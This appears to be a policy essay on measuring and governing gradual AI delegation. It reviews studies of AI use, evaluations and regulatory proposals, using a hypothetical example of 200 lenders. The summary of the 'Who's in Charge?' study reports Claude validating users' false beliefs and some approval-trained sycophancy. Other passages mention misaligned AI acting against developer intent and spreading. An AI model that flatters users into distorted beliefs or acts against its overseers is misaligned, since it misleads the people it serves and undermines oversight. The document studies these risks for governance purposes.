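A company can see much more when it studies itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the AI agents that staff worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted the tools. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now spend time on what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes building tools to track what the agents are doing.

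Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* describes an earlier study in which Anthropic's engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks. That figure reflects which tasks the engineers judged safe to delegate, whereas reading time measures whether people could still check the work if they wanted to.

Suppose an employee's AI agents produce output that would take 20 hours a week to read, and she has four hours to read it. She reads a fifth of it. If the agents' output doubles and she still has four hours, she reads a tenth. The share she doesn't review has risen from 80% to 90%, although nobody decided that she should check less.

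This comes closer to measuring delegation than anything in the Index, but it covers one firm, which makes the product and has reshaped its work around it. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other companies. They may be right about the direction, but a bank with older software and a cautious compliance department could easily be years behind, or could end up with a different pattern of delegation.

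### Disempowerment in single conversations

Another group at Anthropic worked with outside researchers to look for harm to the people doing the delegating. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) drew on 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk.

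Sharma and colleagues describe three kinds of distortion in conversations with Claude. Reality distortion occurs, for example, when Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. In value judgment distortion, users let Claude settle moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In action distortion, they hand over personal decisions or actions, and some sent partners and relatives messages written by Claude without changing a word. Sharma and colleagues refer to the "potential" for each distortion because a transcript rarely shows what a user's own values were or what the user did next.

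| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for the other two kinds | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 each |
| Signs that a user acted on or adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user took an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustration. At that volume, the rate in the first row would mean 76,000 conversations daily. They think the rates in the last two rows are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate rating, compared with under 1% in software development.

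They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that trained its models to maximise approval could make the problem worse. The cause of the rise is unclear. New models came out around then, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

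Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the study's four authors, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study distinguishes its concept of disempowerment from the one in that paper. In the study's sense, a person is disempowered if their beliefs are false, or if their judgments or actions don't fit their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered than before. The same is true of a loan officer who understands that software has taken her job and finds another that suits her, although society may have lost one of the people who could have questioned a decision to refuse a loan.

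Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much individual disempowerment. They suggest, but don't test, a way the two could be linked. If people whose judgment AI has distorted can outproduce people who work without AI, competition will favour the former, and more of the economy's output will reflect values that nobody quite holds.

### Can a model test capture the same worry?

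*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn the concern into a test for models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the answers of 25 models by deducting points from ten.

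The fourth behaviour is closest to delegation. A simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently declined, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. With these reasons added, average scores were 59.5% for Anthropic's models, 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. The models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway.

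More capable models don't reliably do better. Three Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% on keeping social boundaries, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. People also disagree about what counts as good behaviour in these tests. When 468 crowdworkers marked a sample of the answers, o3 agreed with their average more closely than the workers agreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues don't want developers to treat the scores as a target, and they point out that every test is a single exchange in English.

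A company could still include such a test in its safety framework, since developers can measure this behaviour before release, which they can't do with delegation. But the test concerns users who are undecided and whom a model might influence either way. The 200 lenders have already made up their minds, so if a model kept telling them to make their own credit decisions, it would score well on the test but they would buy a different model.

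### The UK institute's work on society

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is best known for testing models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute's way of operating as centred on getting access to the most advanced models before release.

The institute recognised this gap early on. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* acknowledges that the institute's focus "to date" had been on how models themselves could be misused or cause harm, and says the risks also depend on the systems around them. Around the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers announced £8.5 million for research meant to broaden the institute's remit, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ*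 (2024) told applicants that the money was for helping society manage the changes AI might bring, to complement the testing of models.

The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the winners from more than 300 teams that applied. Each got up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total. The projects include studies of how automation affects operators' skills, what could go wrong when local governments use AI in their decisions, AI agents in judicial decision-making, and how to investigate and learn from systemic incidents. These projects are much closer to the lending example than tests of whether a model can help with a pathogen are, but none of the 20 titles indicates a plan to count how many decisions people have handed over.

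The AI Security Institute later set up a Societal Resilience Team. In a July 2025 post, it said it did so because connected AI agents could cause instability in sectors such as finance, and because human operators could rely on wrong outputs. In March 2026 it published an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, which its feed described as a way to monitor what tasks agents perform. This public monitoring covers more than one company's customers. However, the existence of a tool for assessing loans doesn't show how many applications lenders use it for, or whether a person checks the results.

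All this work is small compared with the testing of models. The AI Security Institute lists societal resilience as one research area among several, and most of the others, such as safeguards, control and autonomy, are about what models can do or how to restrain them. Its recent publications are mostly about these subjects too. When it announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, it listed societal resilience third, after evaluations of high-risk capabilities and tests of safeguards.

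The AI Security Institute has little power in either side of its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it can't legally compel companies even to share their models. On the page explaining its interest in wider society, the institute also repeated the government's plan to legislate for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, rather than introduce "new blanket rules" on the use of AI.

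### The missing white-collar jobs

Labour statistics cover everyone with a job, not just one AI provider's customers. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people employers never hired, and the report identifies AI as a possible cause.

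Jobs that were never advertised are harder to study than layoffs, which have a date and an employer who can be asked for a reason. They leave no record, so researchers can only infer them by comparing actual employment with a trend line, and the result depends on the trend. Suppose white-collar employment was exactly on trend in April 2023. Then 700,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs are a real decline and the other 800,000 are growth that didn't happen. If the trend had been half as steep, the gap would be 1.1 million. Employers also had other reasons to hold back, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and many technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic.

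Wilmers and colleagues show one company, Anthropic, hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its agents took on more work. That fits the Burning Glass pattern, but Anthropic is a very unusual employer.

In July, however, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many openings as people looking for work. Anthropic sells AI, but its chief executive had spent the previous weeks warning of lasting job losses, so it isn't clear which finding would have suited the company. The two reports can both be true, because a graduate who would once have become an analyst may now work in a hospital and so not count as unemployed.

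People can also read too much reassurance into usage data. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) drew on the January Index, a sample from 2 million conversations, to report that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. A classifier can detect that a user worked closely with Claude, but not whether the user's employer then decided it needed one analyst instead of two.

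### Two hundred lenders in the data

Suppose the lenders' software uses a model to assess every application from the start, and nothing changes over five years except how many of the model's recommendations a loan officer reads.

| Source | At 5% unreviewed | At 90% unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, API data | Loan assessments count as automation | The same |
| Study of disempowerment in chats | Lending software is outside the sample | The same |
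| HumanAgencyBench | The model's score | The same |
| Analysis of agent tools | Tools for assessing loans exist | The same |
| National employment figures | 3,800 reviewing officers, among millions of office workers | 400, if lenders cut the jobs |
| A study inside each lender, like Anthropic's of its own staff | Officers read 95% of recommendations | Officers read 10% |

Only the last two rows change, and the fifth barely does. The 3,400 lost jobs average 57 a month, far too few to notice in national figures.

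The Index would do better if lenders used AI only for the decisions they leave unreviewed. The sector's traffic would then grow from 100,000 assessments a year to 1.8 million. If four developers split the market evenly, each developer's count would rise from 25,000 to 450,000. But a developer can't tell from an eighteenfold increase whether lenders are delegating more, whether it has won customers from a competitor, or whether people are borrowing more. To turn its count into a share, it needs the total number of credit decisions, which only the lenders collectively have.

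A single provider's logs are better than model tests for studying the diffusion effects that Goemans and colleagues describe, because they record use, but they don't cover the whole economy. Even if one of these developers somehow learned that the figure was 90%, no rule would require the developer, the lenders or the supervisor to act.

### Does measurement have to come first?

It is arguably too early for a trigger, because nobody can set a sensible limit on something they don't yet know how to count. The United States began monthly surveys of unemployment in 1940, but Congress did not create a programme that automatically extends benefits when a state's unemployment passes set levels until 1970. An index that began in early 2025 is very new by comparison. Basic definitions are also unsettled, as the gap between automation and delegation shows.

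In model-level governance, commitments came before good measurements. Anthropic committed to capability thresholds in 2023, before it had settled tests for many of them, and spent years finding out how unclear the thresholds were. This partly supports waiting, because thresholds without good measurements caused a great deal of trouble. It also shows that a company or government that is worried enough will make a commitment first and work on the measurement afterwards.

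Little of the present work is heading towards a number that a threshold could use, and timing doesn't explain that either. The unemployment rate can trigger extra benefits because public agencies collect it regularly, ask much the same questions each time and cover employers who would rather not be counted. Anthropic decides for itself what to publish and when. It changed its methods in June, and in mid-November its public dashboard was still dated 26 June. Better classifiers won't fill in the missing denominator or show whether anyone read the output. For lending, at least, a lender's own records should already show which applications a person looked at before the decision went out, but nobody has the authority to ask all 200 lenders for the figure.

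## Proposals to govern organisations, agents and whole sectors

Since 2024, researchers have proposed rules for AI companies, individual AI agents and all the leading labs at once, instead of for individual models. They have also proposed ways for society to cope with AI that is already in use. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a broad case for looking beyond the model, even though Google DeepMind runs a model-level framework of its own.

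### What a model test can't predict

Goemans and colleagues think that model-level governance, meaning measures "informed by an AI model's capability profile", becomes less effective as more of AI's ability comes from outside the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed an inference gain when it beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An example of systems gain is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Earlier research found that adding specialised data could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would, which suggests how large the asset gain from scarce data might be.

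All of these make an AI system better at some task, so a tester with the right tools or data could in principle find them. But with diffusion effects, such as monoculture, widespread use can produce a "collective capability" that "cannot be predicted at the model level". For these effects, Goemans and colleagues recommend entity governance (rules for the organisations that develop and deploy AI) and agent governance (rules for what people delegate to agents and how agents deal with one another). They add that the harm will also depend on sector regulation and society's resilience.

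They also admit that entity governance works poorly when responsibility is spread over many parties, as it usually is with a diffusion effect. Forecasting is difficult too, because even "nowcasting", or establishing where things stand today, is hard. For the lenders, nowcasting would mean finding out what share of credit decisions nobody reviews now.

Critics may say that it is too early for all this, and that spreading effort over many kinds of governance will produce a thin and fragmented patchwork. Goemans and colleagues reply that if governments wait until model-level governance has demonstrably failed, they will have nothing ready to replace it. The main proposals divide up the work as follows:

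| Proposal | Unit | Trigger | Duty-holder | Required act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-based regulation | One AI company | High spending on AI research | That company | Left open, from disclosure to licensing |
| Agent infrastructure | One running copy of an agent | The agent deals with someone else | Developers, users and online platforms | Identify the agent, keep records, let people stop or undo its actions |
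| Macroprudential layer | The leading labs' internal AI systems, singly and together | Risk scores and the pace of progress across labs | Labs and a government coordinator | Add tests, audits and restrictions as risk rises |
| Societal adaptation | A path from AI use to harm | Good enough evidence for that path | Governments, companies and others | Prevent the harmful use, block the harm or repair the damage |
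| Measures against gradual disempowerment | An economy, state or culture | None set | Mostly governments | Track AI's influence, limit it and strengthen people's |

### Rules for the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies. Rules triggered by a model's compute can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give companies a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would instead cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They disagree somewhat about what such a company should have to do, so they only sketch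 the options, from publishing safety information to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach has a clear advantage for slow changes because companies would report at regular intervals, whether or not they had released anything. Companies adjust their models all the time, so it is hard to say when a model is "new" and its developer owes the public a report. The regular reports they suggest cover new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, but could also include how customers are using a five-year-old model.

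The lenders would be exempt, since none of them spends $1 billion on developing AI. Basing the threshold on unreviewed decisions instead wouldn't necessarily help. To spare small businesses, a law might cover only firms that make more than 100,000 such decisions a year. At 90% delegation, each lender in the example would make 9,000, well below the threshold, even though together they would make 1.8 million.

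Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of regulating how AI is used because of the burden this would impose. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required larger firms to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to services or jobs. They accept that this might be reasonable for a bank that lets AI decide loan applications. But the bill's definition of a decision also covered many of the small choices that lead up to one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that determined who saw the ad.

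The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure delegation across an economy. Suppose software places a job advertisement, screens the applications, schedules the interviews and ranks the candidates, and then a manager chooses one. The firm has delegated 80% of its decisions if all five steps count as decisions, but none if only the last one does. Delegation is easier to measure in lending, because most people would agree that the decision is whether to grant the loan.

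The US government is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI companies, like those in finance. According to an article in Lawfare (2026), its rules would legally bind every frontier AI developer, and a federal agency would supervise it. Critics fear the industry would capture such a body or that it would stifle innovation. Its members would be the developers, so, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, it would not cover a lender.

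### Names and records for AI agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call for more shared technical systems outside the agents, which they compare to traffic lights and roundabouts. They observe that most work on AI safety instead tries to change how the AI behaves, which is like making roads safer by training drivers.

An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, much as a serial number identifies a product. Identity binding would connect that copy to a person or company accountable for it. A certificate could state which tools the agent has and how much it may do alone. An oversight layer would let someone reject an action before the agent carries it out, and a rollback would undo an action afterwards.

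In the lending example, an agent's certificate might allow it to approve car loans of up to $20,000 by itself. For larger loans, the oversight layer would record whether an officer had approved the recommendation. If a supervisor could collect these records from all lenders, it could calculate the share of unreviewed loans directly.

Chan and colleagues don't propose this, and they leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment to keep their subject manageable. But they suggest that separate channels for agents' online traffic could help economists study the effects of large-scale agent activity. These channels would show how many transactions agents made, but not how many of those transactions a person had checked.

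Records of human approval can also mislead. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore an oversight layer that flags too many actions, or trust the machine too readily. An officer who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, but the log shows 200 human approvals. Certificates have also been unreliable. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and one researcher found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

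Agent IDs threaten privacy because they can reveal what someone does online, and they can make whistleblowing harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities and release them only when necessary. Measuring delegation would be less intrusive than tracing a crime, since the supervisor would need only two totals from each lender and no borrowers' names.

Getting everyone to use compatible systems is harder. If the four developers that serve the lenders each kept a different kind of record, nobody could simply add the records up. A poor standard can also last for decades once everyone depends on it. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it offline worldwide, because networks couldn't verify the routes that others announced. Networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the routing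 system.

### What bank supervisors changed after 2008

Before the financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked banks one at a time. If a bank has €100 billion of assets and €5 billion of capital, its leverage is 20, and a 5% fall in the value of its assets wipes out its capital. Checking this ratio at each bank is useful, but it misses the danger in the earlier example, where ten banks all held the same bonds.

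Inspecting banks one at a time also misses risk that builds up over time. In a boom, borrowers repay, house prices rise and each bank's loans look safer than usual, so every bank can pass its inspection while the whole system takes on more debt. When the boom ends, each bank protects itself by lending less, which makes the recession worse. After 2008, supervisors added "macroprudential" tools, which target risk across the whole system.

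One of these is the countercyclical capital buffer in Basel III, the international standards for banks. Supervisors compare a country's total private credit, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. The standard guide calls for no extra capital while the gap is at most 2 percentage points, and for the maximum, 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, once the gap reaches 10 points. In between,

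extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

If the trend is 100% of GDP and actual credit is 106%, the gap is 6 points and the guide gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to hold €625 million more capital, even if its own lending hadn't grown. Supervisors make the final decision, and they can release the buffer in a downturn so that banks keep lending.

Here the trigger belongs to the whole system, but the duty falls on each bank. That is the combination that most AI rules lack.

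### Can the same tools work for AI?

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six parts of Basel III to AI labs. A government coordinator would collect reports from the labs and look for shared weaknesses, such as a jailbreak that works on models from two or more labs. The labs most important to the sector would face stricter rules, as the largest banks do. All the requirements would tighten when AI was advancing unusually fast.

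Mehta also proposes a risk score for each model m:

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m).

In the score C × A × R, C is the effective compute used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous models, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed ones. Both run from 0 to 1. If C is 10²⁶ operations, A is 0.5 and R is 0.1, the score is 5 × 10²⁴. If the lab then connects the same model to four times as many of its systems, R rises to 0.4 and the score to 2 × 10²⁵. The score can therefore rise without any new training, bringing more audits and tighter restrictions.

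Mehta restricts the proposal to systems that labs use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated, so it would not cover the lenders. Even if a later version covered them, the score might not change. The model reaches the same 200 lenders with the same tools throughout, and neither A nor R obviously rises when a loan officer stops reading its recommendations.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. AI has no agreed equivalent of capital or leverage, and no balance sheet that an auditor can check. Markets don't constantly reprice a lab's risk as they do a bank's. AI can change within weeks, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to a failing banking system, but there is no such backstop if a misaligned AI system spreads. An AI buffer could therefore look rigorous while giving false assurance, so Mehta treats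 the scores as measurements that still need testing.

Some of these differences matter less for delegation than for capability, because supervisors can count the unreviewed decisions within a sector and add them up, which nobody can do with a model's capability. Supervisors could also copy the buffer's structure. For example, a rule could require every lender to keep enough trained officers to review 20% of its own applications once half of the sector's credit decisions go unreviewed.

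At 500 reviews a year per officer, each lender would need four officers, two more than it has at the end of the example. If an officer costs $100,000 a year, the 400 extra officers needed across the sector would cost $40 million a year. Returning to the original level of review would take 3,400 more officers and cost $340 million a year. Because the rule would apply to every lender, a careful lender that kept its staff wouldn't lose customers to its rivals by doing so.

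Still, loan officers are a weak substitute for capital. Capital absorbs a loss regardless of its cause, but an officer helps only if she notices that something is wrong. Four officers could take back only a fifth of a lender's decisions. No central bank could create enough reviewers overnight if the whole sector needed them at once.

Lenders would also try to meet the rule as cheaply as possible, as banks do. Banks can use their own models to calculate their risk-weighted assets, and some choose favourable assumptions. Under the latest Basel rules, the total therefore can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If a bank's model gives €50 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The equivalent for lending would be a common definition of "review", so that a lender couldn't count a click as a review.

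The power of whoever collects the data is a bigger concern here than privacy. Mehta worries that a government could use a safety reporting system to pressure labs or spy on their capabilities, and that a later government could inherit a voluntary system and abuse it. These risks are smaller for a lender reporting two totals than for a lab reporting its secrets. Mehta would limit by law how officials may use the data and have the system expire unless legislators renew it.

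### Adapting to AI that is already in use

All of these tools are meant to control AI or the firms that use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) instead considers what remains to be done after a capability has spread. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse", and compares this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also build flood defences. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, two of the paper's five co-authors, have also written leading defences of compute thresholds and frontier regulation, and they present adaptation as a complement to such rules.

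A society can intervene at three points to reduce harm from AI. For example, if criminals use AI to write phishing emails, a company can make its employees' addresses harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that a thief gains less (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues apply this to "loss of control to AI decision-makers", which closely resembles the lending example. Nobody intends harm, but institutions rely on AI because it seems efficient, until it makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no person can effectively oversee them. Governments could avoid this by restricting automation in some fields until the systems have proved trustworthy, as they do with new drugs. They could defend against it by requiring human review, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They could remedy it by removing harmful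 AI decision-makers from important roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples and don't claim that any would work.

The drug-trial approach probably wouldn't change much in lending. The lenders' models do what the lenders want and might well make fewer mistakes than people, so they would pass the trials. A lender could then use them for 10% of its decisions or for all of them. The trials can show that a model is safe to use, but not what happens to lending if staff forget how to work without it.

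Shared incident reports are more promising, since they could reveal patterns that no lender sees alone, such as five lenders refusing the same creditworthy applicants. Bernardi and colleagues also mention requiring AI companies to report aggregate data on how people use their systems. They warn, however, that AI often contributes to harm far more indirectly and diffusely than smoking does, and that action on smoking took decades even after people widely understood the danger.

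This approach doesn't specify who must act or when. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. The possible measures it lists include human review, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and teaching people to judge media critically. The company that sells the DNA is the obvious party to make responsible for screening, but a government would still have to decide who is responsible for addressing a gradual loss of skills across lending.

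### Leaving it to the sectors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that it rarely makes sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where it will be used. For example, a phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link. The model that writes the text has no access to the website behind the link, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The best defences are therefore downstream, in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

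The same reasoning applies well to lending. A model that recommends approving a loan cannot determine whether an officer will read the recommendation, but the lender knows, and a financial supervisor can ask the lender. On this view, existing regulators should lead, because they know their sectors and already have authority over the firms. This would avoid requiring AI companies to monitor their customers or a new agency to learn how credit works.

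*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others belong where people use it. Lending needs both kinds of protection. If a popular model wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant, its developer can correct the fault for all its customers, while the lenders might take months to find it. But only the lenders can put a person back in charge of a decision.

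Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they put people's overreliance on flawed models outside their essay's scope. In a later guide to their views, published on AI as Normal Technology (2025), they say they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. Their general advice to policymakers, in slides by Narayanan for a World Bank conference, is to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". These two goals can conflict, because promoting diffusion encourages lenders to automate, and the sector becomes less resilient if they dismiss their officers in the process. A reserve of trained officers would be one way to achieve both goals.

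A sector regulator that learned 90% of decisions went unreviewed might also have no reason to object, unless the law also required it to preserve the sector's ability to work without AI. Its job is typically to keep lenders solvent and ensure they treat borrowers fairly, and in the example the lenders are profitable and each decision may be fair.

The other weakness is fragmentation, since gradual disempowerment would have to happen across many sectors and each regulator would see only its own. Finance had this problem before 2008, when different American agencies supervised different kinds of institution. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of those agencies look for dangers to the whole system. A similar council for AI could compare delegation across sectors, but its members would first have to agree on what counts as a decision.

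### When people like the trend

Kulveit and colleagues suggest four kinds of response to gradual disempowerment: measuring it, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and learning how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with human interests. The last is a research programme rather than a policy. They expect limits such as compulsory human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries that avoid them can gain an advantage. In the example, each lender would need 20 officers for full review instead of the two it keeps, at an extra cost of about $1.8 million a year. That gives lenders a strong reason to move the work to a country without the rule. Because of incentives like this, Kulveit and colleagues think governments would have to coordinate internationally.

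Borrowers also have reason to resist, since they like quick answers. To slow the change, a supervisor would have to make a popular service worse to prevent a harm that nobody has yet seen. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive option exists, such as investing in resilience. A cap on delegation would be hard to justify by that standard today. A duty to report the unreviewed share would be much easier to justify, because lenders could go on automating as before.

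People may also disagree about what to preserve. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which sets out a way to measure resilience to advanced AI, notes a tension between keeping an existing system intact and letting it change into something better. Paying loan officers to stay might protect a skill that society will need, or a job that AI does better. To help settle this, supervisors could, for instance, occasionally make lenders work without AI for a week and record what went wrong.

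Bank supervisors face the same resistance when they raise the countercyclical buffer, because they must do so during a boom, when credit is easy and voters are content. They got that power only after a crash had shown how much damage could occur without it. No comparable crash has happened with delegation, and Christiano's account of a slow failure gives reason to doubt that one would come early enough for people to act on it.

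## Did the available tools shape which dangers got attention?

None of the tools in force would require anyone to respond if AI made 90% of lending decisions without review. That doesn't show that the tools distracted people from the problem, because researchers and officials might have paid just as little attention to delegation if nobody had ever tested a model.

There are three rival explanations for why some dangers got more attention than others. People may have concentrated on the dangers they could test for, because researchers could publish work on tests and officials could require them. Or people may have feared engineered pathogens and hostile AI first, and built tests because of those fears. Or another factor, such as who paid for the work, what skills people had, or what companies and governments would accept, may have shaped both the tools and the priorities.

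| Explanation | When attention to a danger should rise | What should happen to a danger with no test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools guided attention | After someone develops a test for it | It gets little attention, even from people who think it serious |
| Beliefs produced the tools | When people become worried, with or without a test | Attention can grow, and people then try to build tools |
| A shared cause produced both | When money, skills or political limits change | It depends on whether funders, companies and governments accept work on it |

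All three can be partly true. Fear of a danger can lead to a test, and the test can create jobs for people who work on that danger. "Attention" also has two meanings, since people can know about a danger without spending time or money on it.

### How a policy tool can influence the people who use it

Political scientists have studied this question in other fields. John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described advocates who have a favourite solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. Supporters of urban public transport first presented it as a cure for traffic jams, later as a cure for air pollution, and then as a way to save energy.

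Capability evaluations partly fit this story. The team that became METR was already testing models when AI became a political issue in 2023. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that scaling policies appeared when hopes for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. Famous researchers had just warned of catastrophe, and Britain was about to hold the first international summit on AI safety. But METR's founders had designed their tests for a danger they already feared, rather than looking for a problem the tests could address.

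Pierre Lascoumes and Patrick Le Galès argued in *Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments* (2007) that policy tools are never neutral, because each reflects a particular view of the problem. For example, a government that requires calorie labels treats obesity as a lack of information, while one that taxes sugar treats it as a matter of price. After some years of labelling, officials have plenty of data on what shoppers read but little on what they can afford. Similarly, a government that tests models treats AI risk as a property of the model.

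In *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation* (2014), Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons traced how a community of economists, officials, consultants and traders formed around emissions trading, developed it and promoted it in new places. Capability evaluations have a similar community in METR, Apollo Research (another organisation that tests models), government institutes and company safety teams. On this theory, such a community should respond to a new worry by trying to build a test for it. Sturgeon and colleagues did that for human agency with HumanAgencyBench.

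These theories make it plausible that tools influenced attention to AI risks, but the evidence has to come from AI itself.

### Rules that admit only testable risks

Some written rules cover a danger only if someone can test for it. Under OpenAI's five criteria, a risk that the company can't measure with capability evaluations gets no threshold, however severe it might be. Similarly, Anthropic tests whether models can automate research only in the field of AI, partly because that field is easier to assess. Such rules also affect what staff work on. Karnofsky describes Anthropic staff changing their priorities to meet thresholds, although they moved between defences against misuse, theft and misaligned models.

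OpenAI, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum all published their criteria in 2025, so those criteria can't be the reason people neglected certain dangers in 2023.

However, a company's staff may follow a rule long before the company writes it down, and there are earlier traces of this one. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues left structural risks out of their case for capability evaluations because those risks depend so heavily on factors outside the model. Before listing a risk in December 2024, the drafters of the EU's code of practice considered whether a developer could meaningfully assess it. So the practice of leaving out risks that model tests can't capture is at least as old as the best-known case for such tests. But Shevlane and colleagues proposed the tests and excluded structural risks in the same paper, so we can't tell from the dates which choice led to the other.

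Persuasion doesn't fit well with the view that the available tools guided attention. OpenAI graded its models' persuasiveness on a scale for more than a year, then dropped the category. Having a test was therefore not enough to keep the company's attention on persuasion.

### Why Google DeepMind set structural risks aside

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its research plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper takes AGI to mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts the dangers into four areas and addresses two of them.

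| Area | How the harm arises | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm | Covered: keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Covered: improve oversight and training, and limit the damage if they fail |
| Mistakes | The AI doesn't know that its actions will cause harm | Left out: ordinary safety engineering should make severe cases much rarer |
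| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and none is at fault alone | Left out, for the reasons below |

They give two main reasons for leaving out structural risks. The category is much bigger than the others, and each risk in it often needs its own approach. Structural risks are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions.

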